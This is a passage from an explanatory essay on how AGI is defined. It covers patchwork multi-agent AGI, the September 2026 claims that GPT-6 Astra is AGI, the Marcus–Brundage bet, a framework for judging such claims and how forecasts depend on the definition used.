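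Genewein and colleagues point out another candidate for what is generally intelligent, the process that trains a model. AIXI is a theoretical agent that would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula, though no computer could run it. It is a method of learning rather than an already trained program. They argue that a fair comparison would therefore match AIXI against a language model's design and training method together, or else give AIXI the same training data as the model. Someone who thinks of intelligence as learning might therefore say that the general intelligence lies in the training process, and that a finished model, whose weights no longer change, is only one of its products.

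### General ability from many narrow agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI alone. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. Each agent in a patchwork would pass tasks to others with better skills or tools, so that together they could do all the tasks the definition requires.

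Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report, which an orchestrator puts together from the work of agents with different tools, such as web search and code execution. They say the group can do financial analysis even though no single agent in it can.

Here, collaboration between agents produces general ability, which reverses the order in the claim that agentic AI extends AGI. In *From AGI to ASI*, by contrast, the agents are already AGIs when they begin to collaborate. Matija Franklin is an author of both papers, which treat the two routes as possibilities, not rival predictions.

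The argument is partly economic. The best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper specialists and need software to direct each job to the right one. Tomašev and colleagues describe the resulting AGI as a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, not as an entity. It might develop gradually as agents gained skills, or suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator. Shared standards for connecting agents would speed up this development by making new agents easier to add.

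Falling prices weaken this argument. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. Suppose a job costs $1 with a general model and 10 cents with a specialist. If both prices fell at that rate for two years, the saving would shrink from 90 cents to about half a cent, and few customers would bother to set up a group of specialists for it. A company with a billion such jobs still would, since it would save about $5 million.

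Single agents have also improved greatly since December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. Even their financial example depends on how someone divides the tools. A current general model with all the tools could attempt the whole report, although teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

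A patchwork would be hard to recognise, because no developer would have a single new system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. They would also monitor which agents work together, since a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information might be acting as the core of a larger system.

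It is also unclear whom to compare a group of agents with. A thousand agents that together outperform one person may be no more impressive than a thousand employees who do the same. Morris and colleagues' grid compares AI with different skilled people for each task, so its human baseline is already a kind of group. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single person, and compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years.

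### Three specialists and a router

Suppose a company has three AI specialists, one each for keeping accounts, drafting leases and writing letters. A program called a router reads each request and chooses which specialist should handle it. To the owner, this looks like one assistant that can do three jobs. If the company then buys a vineyard and the owner asks when to harvest the grapes, none of the specialists is built to answer.

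None of the three specialists knows about grape growing. The router could keep a record of which specialist gives the best answers, but this would improve only its choice among the three. One specialist could study grape growing, but then that specialist would be doing the learning and becoming less narrow. The router could also look for a grape specialist elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to find other agents in shared directories or buy missing skills in a market, much as a company hires someone.

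If only behaviour matters, hiring a specialist counts as learning, because the group can now do something it couldn't do before. But hiring works only when somebody has already built the right specialist, so a group that depends on it can't handle a problem that is new to everyone, such as a previously unseen vine disease. To solve such a problem, at least one member has to learn from experience, or the members have to break it into parts they already understand. A patchwork of specialists can therefore meet a definition based on existing skills much more easily than one based on learning.

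The goal raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the owner asks the system to make the vineyard profitable without breaking its lease. A simple router might send the question of how to cut costs to the accounts specialist and the question of what the lease forbids to the lease specialist, then return both answers. If the cheapest option is to let the fences decay and the lease requires the company to maintain them, no part of the system will detect the conflict, because the system is a set of tools and only the owner has the whole goal in mind.

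The router could instead keep the goal, compare the answers, reject the saving on fences and request another saving. It would then be an orchestrator, and would need to understand accounts and leases well enough to see how they affect each other. Much of the group's general ability would be in one member. This is a serious problem for the idea of AGI made entirely from narrow parts, because combining specialists is itself a general task.

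Tomašev and colleagues would answer that a group can have aims and beliefs that differ from those of its members. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who showed how this can happen in human groups. Suppose the specialists vote on whether to plant vines in a rented field, which makes sense only if it is profitable and the lease allows it:

| Specialist | Profitable? | Allowed? | Plant? |
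|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | yes | yes | yes |
| Leases | yes | no | no |
| Letters | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

A router that takes the majority view on each condition will plant the vines, although two of the three specialists think it shouldn't. A voting procedure can therefore produce a group judgment without any one member holding it, even when the router only counts votes. But someone still had to choose the procedure and the questions, in this case a person.

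Tomašev and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of this people may do. In one passage, the main human role in a patchwork AGI is "orchestration and verification". In another, they consider groups of agents that hire people for narrow or physical jobs, such as picking the grapes. They count these groups as AGI only in a weaker sense, and only if the agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work. Read literally, this condition would exclude the vineyard system if the owner decided what the vineyard was for. Most definitions don't impose such a strict condition on a single machine.

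## Has AGI arrived, and how far does the answer depend on the definition?

A rule that excluded every system whose owner sets its goals would exclude almost every AI product on sale. The two executives who declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived had a much looser standard in mind, though neither defined it precisely.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He presented this as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He said "I think we're there" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026), but also conceded that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

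Brockman considered Astra's ability to operate a computer particularly important and described it as often superhumanly fast. In OpenAI's demonstration video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other jobs, such as booking a tennis court.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations by Huang. In March he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he didn't mention that test in September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but he considers the idea hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done it.

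Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). His remark doesn't strictly contradict Brockman's, because a company's president can sincerely believe that its product fits a term with no fixed meaning. After Huang's claim in March, Fortune (2026) had described a less charitable view, that companies like the term because its vagueness makes it easy to announce progress.

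### How researchers replied

Astra almost completely solved ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize called the model a step-function change but declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra did much worse. The organization's next tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the games measure only one part of AGI. He confidently predicted that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he didn't give an example. If he is right, Astra would fail any definition that requires it to match people at every task, but it could still meet one that requires it to match them at most tasks.

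Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. That reason supports only the weaker conclusion that, without a stable definition, nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026. The comparison notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also found no generally accepted test they could have used. Proposed tests go back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Others include the Lovelace Test, which asks a machine to create something its designers can't explain, and the Coffee Test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

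Astra's scores also varied widely across newer tests. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty.

### Was AGI already here?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

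Musser points out that language and reasoning are separable in people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two aren't so cleanly separated in language models. His argument is about breadth alone, so a model could do most things badly and still qualify as AGI.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to absorb the whole internet. Compared with a person, it would be more compact, read far less, and learn and reason better. Like Chollet, Bach counts prior knowledge against a system, but he sets a higher standard than human-level AGI.

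Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. By itself, this is a poor argument against calling Astra AGI, since most definitions require a machine only to match people. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is more relevant, although he would need a test of creativity to settle it.

### The Marcus and Brundage test

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of current AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had already agreed on a test with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their December 2024 bet, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to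 charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000.

They wrote that four tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four would stretch the most capable people alive. Taken in the order of their list, the tasks are:

| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; understand a new novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
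| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The first two rows contain only six tasks, so a system would need at least two successes from the last row to reach eight. Hardly any person could pass. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which seems right if the test is meant to mark the human level. However, Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, and that can be true even if failing is weak evidence against AGI.

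Roytburg presents the list as making Hendrycks and colleagues' definition more concrete. But the bet came ten months before that definition, and a well-educated adult, the definition's standard, would fail the bet's test.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The task about proofs now looks close to being passed. Claude has formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the clarified rules suggest testing an AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all of them. The judges can also count a task as passed when nobody has attempted it, if they think AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. A list of public successes may therefore understate how many tasks AI could pass.

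In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. A related forecast gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, so the doubts evidently concerned the bet's harder tasks or its earlier deadline.

### Several successes, but whose?

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society uses this case to argue that abilities demonstrated across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. Astra deserves credit for checking the proof but not for finding it.

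Suppose there are ten tests of generality. One system passes only the first six, and another passes only the last six. A news report could truthfully say that AI has passed all ten tests, even though neither system has passed more than six. Headlines about "AI" routinely combine results in this way, so a reader can conclude that one machine has a range of abilities that no single machine has shown.

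The AGI Society's own comparison has a similar weakness, because its table lists only "prior GPT evidence" for Astra on the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Earlier models' results make it likely that Astra would do well too, but they are weaker evidence than testing Astra itself.

A router could connect the two systems in the example, but the tests would then have to be run on the combination, with no human help in choosing between the two. Rules differ on how much combining they allow. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems but accept some tailoring to each task. Marcus used a stricter standard when he predicted that "no single system" would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, a forecast recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*.

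### The answer under each definition

The table applies each definition to the best evidence on current systems. "Untested" means nobody has run the test the definition would require.

| Definition | Threshold | Best current evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | can do many things nobody directly trained it to do | language models did this by 2023 | met |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | good results on office work, but no agreed set of tasks | untested |
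| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in October 2025 | unmet in 2025, untested since |
| Burnell and colleagues | doesn't lag behind people in any of ten faculties | no profile of a real system | untested |
| Legg and Hutter | none | nobody can calculate the score | can't be met or unmet |
| ARC Prize | can learn any skill people can, as efficiently as they do | near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 | untested beyond the games |
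| OpenAI's Charter | outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Claude Fable 5 matched or beat freelancers on 15.8% of projects | unmet |
| OpenAI's looser definition | generally smarter than humans | no specified test | untested |
| Huang's definition in March | can create a $1 billion company | no example as of September 2026 | unmet |
| Marcus and Brundage | eight of ten tasks | Marcus knew of no successes on 3 September 2026 | unmet, with a deadline at the end of 2027 |

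Current systems clearly meet only one of the ten definitions, and it sets no minimum level of performance. For six of the ten, either nobody has run a sufficient test on a current system or nobody can. A confident "no" is therefore nearly as hard to justify as a confident "yes" unless the speaker names a definition.

Whether Brockman's claim holds up also depends on the definition. Tests of real work don't support it under the definition in OpenAI's Charter. The claim is much easier to make under the company's looser definition, which Constantin cites, because that definition is vague.

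### A framework for judging AGI claims

Instead of proposing another definition, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a method for judging whether a definition can support a public verdict. It asks five questions and rates each answer low, partial or high:

- **Testability.** Could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
- **Generality.** Does the definition fix a broad range of subjects in advance, or require success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for?
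- **Autonomy.** Does it say whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- **Comparison.** Does it say whom or what the system must match?
- **Stability.** Will the same rule mean the same thing in a few years, and do changes apply only to later results?

The framework doesn't combine the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements it is meant to expose. It groups definitions by what they count as an achievement:

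| What counts | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Doing paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Position on a grid (Morris and colleagues) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Matching people on mental tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
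| Learning efficiently (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

No group of definitions rates high on stability. Only Morris and colleagues' grid rates high on autonomy, because it explicitly puts autonomy on a separate scale.

Some of the ratings are questionable. The Charter gets only partial credit for autonomy on the grounds that its position is implied but unstated, although its definition opens with "highly autonomous systems". A better reason for partial credit would be that the phrase is ambiguous. The high testability rating for Chollet's definition also seems generous. People can agree on a score in the ARC-AGI games, but no test covers every skill that people can learn.

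A separate audit of the institutions behind a definition records who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. Outside checking is more important when whoever makes a claim has a financial interest in it, though that interest doesn't make the claim false. Nvidia profits from demand for chips and OpenAI from demand for Astra, and neither Huang nor Brockman named an independent body to confirm his claim.

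The framework's author tried it on a common argument from 2023 to 2025, that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks. This argument succeeds only if its proponent may choose the tasks, which makes the standard easier than it sounds. It fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also uses a well-educated adult for comparison but requires the AI to match that adult across all ten abilities. A model that writes better essays than most graduates but remembers nothing the next day would meet the argument's standard but not this definition.

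Applying the five questions to Huang's definition from March shows that a simple test isn't always a good one. Success would be fairly easy to check, because investors can value a company. But one lucky product could be enough, and that would be little evidence of generality. Luria's two examples, a person working with an AI and an agent working alone, show that Huang also didn't specify how much autonomy the AI needs. And since hardly any people have founded a $1 billion company, the test doesn't match any ordinary idea of human-level ability.

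One person designed this framework, chose the definitions and assigned all the ratings, and nobody has tested whether other people would assign the same ratings. Its author acknowledges this. The framework is also meant to settle disputes in which a public verdict has legal or financial consequences. A regulator who wants early warning might accept some false alarms, and a forecaster might prefer a definition tied to a trend that is easy to measure.

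### What each definition does to forecasts

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. Respondents to the same survey gave even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*.

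Changing the description of the future machine moved the predicted date by 69 years. This gap is hard to explain by logic, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every task in every job. Some respondents may have been thinking about how long employers and laws would take to adapt, or may have felt that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks.

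Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions about general AI. The weaker one requires abilities that a typical college graduate would have, such as solving school mathematics problems from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. One system must have all the skills and be able to explain how it works, according to The Decoder. The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), also requires the system to be able to direct a robot in assembling a model car and to pass a two-hour Turing test.

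In October 2025, forecasters expected the weaker system in August 2027 and the stronger one in October 2033. By 15 March 2026, the forecast for the stronger system had moved to September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the page. These forecasts predate Astra, so they don't reflect its release.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones tied to work that AI can do for its own developers. The leading AI company reaches one of these, the Automated Coder, when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A more demanding milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean this second milestone when it charts how its authors' views have changed.

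| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | weakly general AI | August 2027 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | general AI, including work with a robot | September 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the author |
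| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the author |

The November figures come from the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which moved its forecasts much earlier. All its authors also think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

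Definitions explain only part of the spread in these dates. Matching experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is a higher standard than matching a college graduate, yet forecasters at the AI Futures Project think AI could meet it only months after the date Metaculus gave for its weaker system. They made their forecast a year later, after AI had improved a great deal, and they may also expect faster progress than most other forecasters do. In early 2026, two of them disagreed by two years about when the Automated Coder would arrive, even though they used the same definition.

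The robot requirement probably accounts for much of the gap between the forecasts on the two Metaculus questions, because AI's physical skills lag behind its work on a computer. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2032 may therefore agree about software but define AGI differently.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, prefers to use interest rates as a sign of AGI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres. Roytburg reports that Astra's release added little.

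Share prices are harder to interpret. After Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2% while CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin considers interest rates a clearer signal, but they reflect investors' expectations of how AI will affect the economy, which can be wrong.
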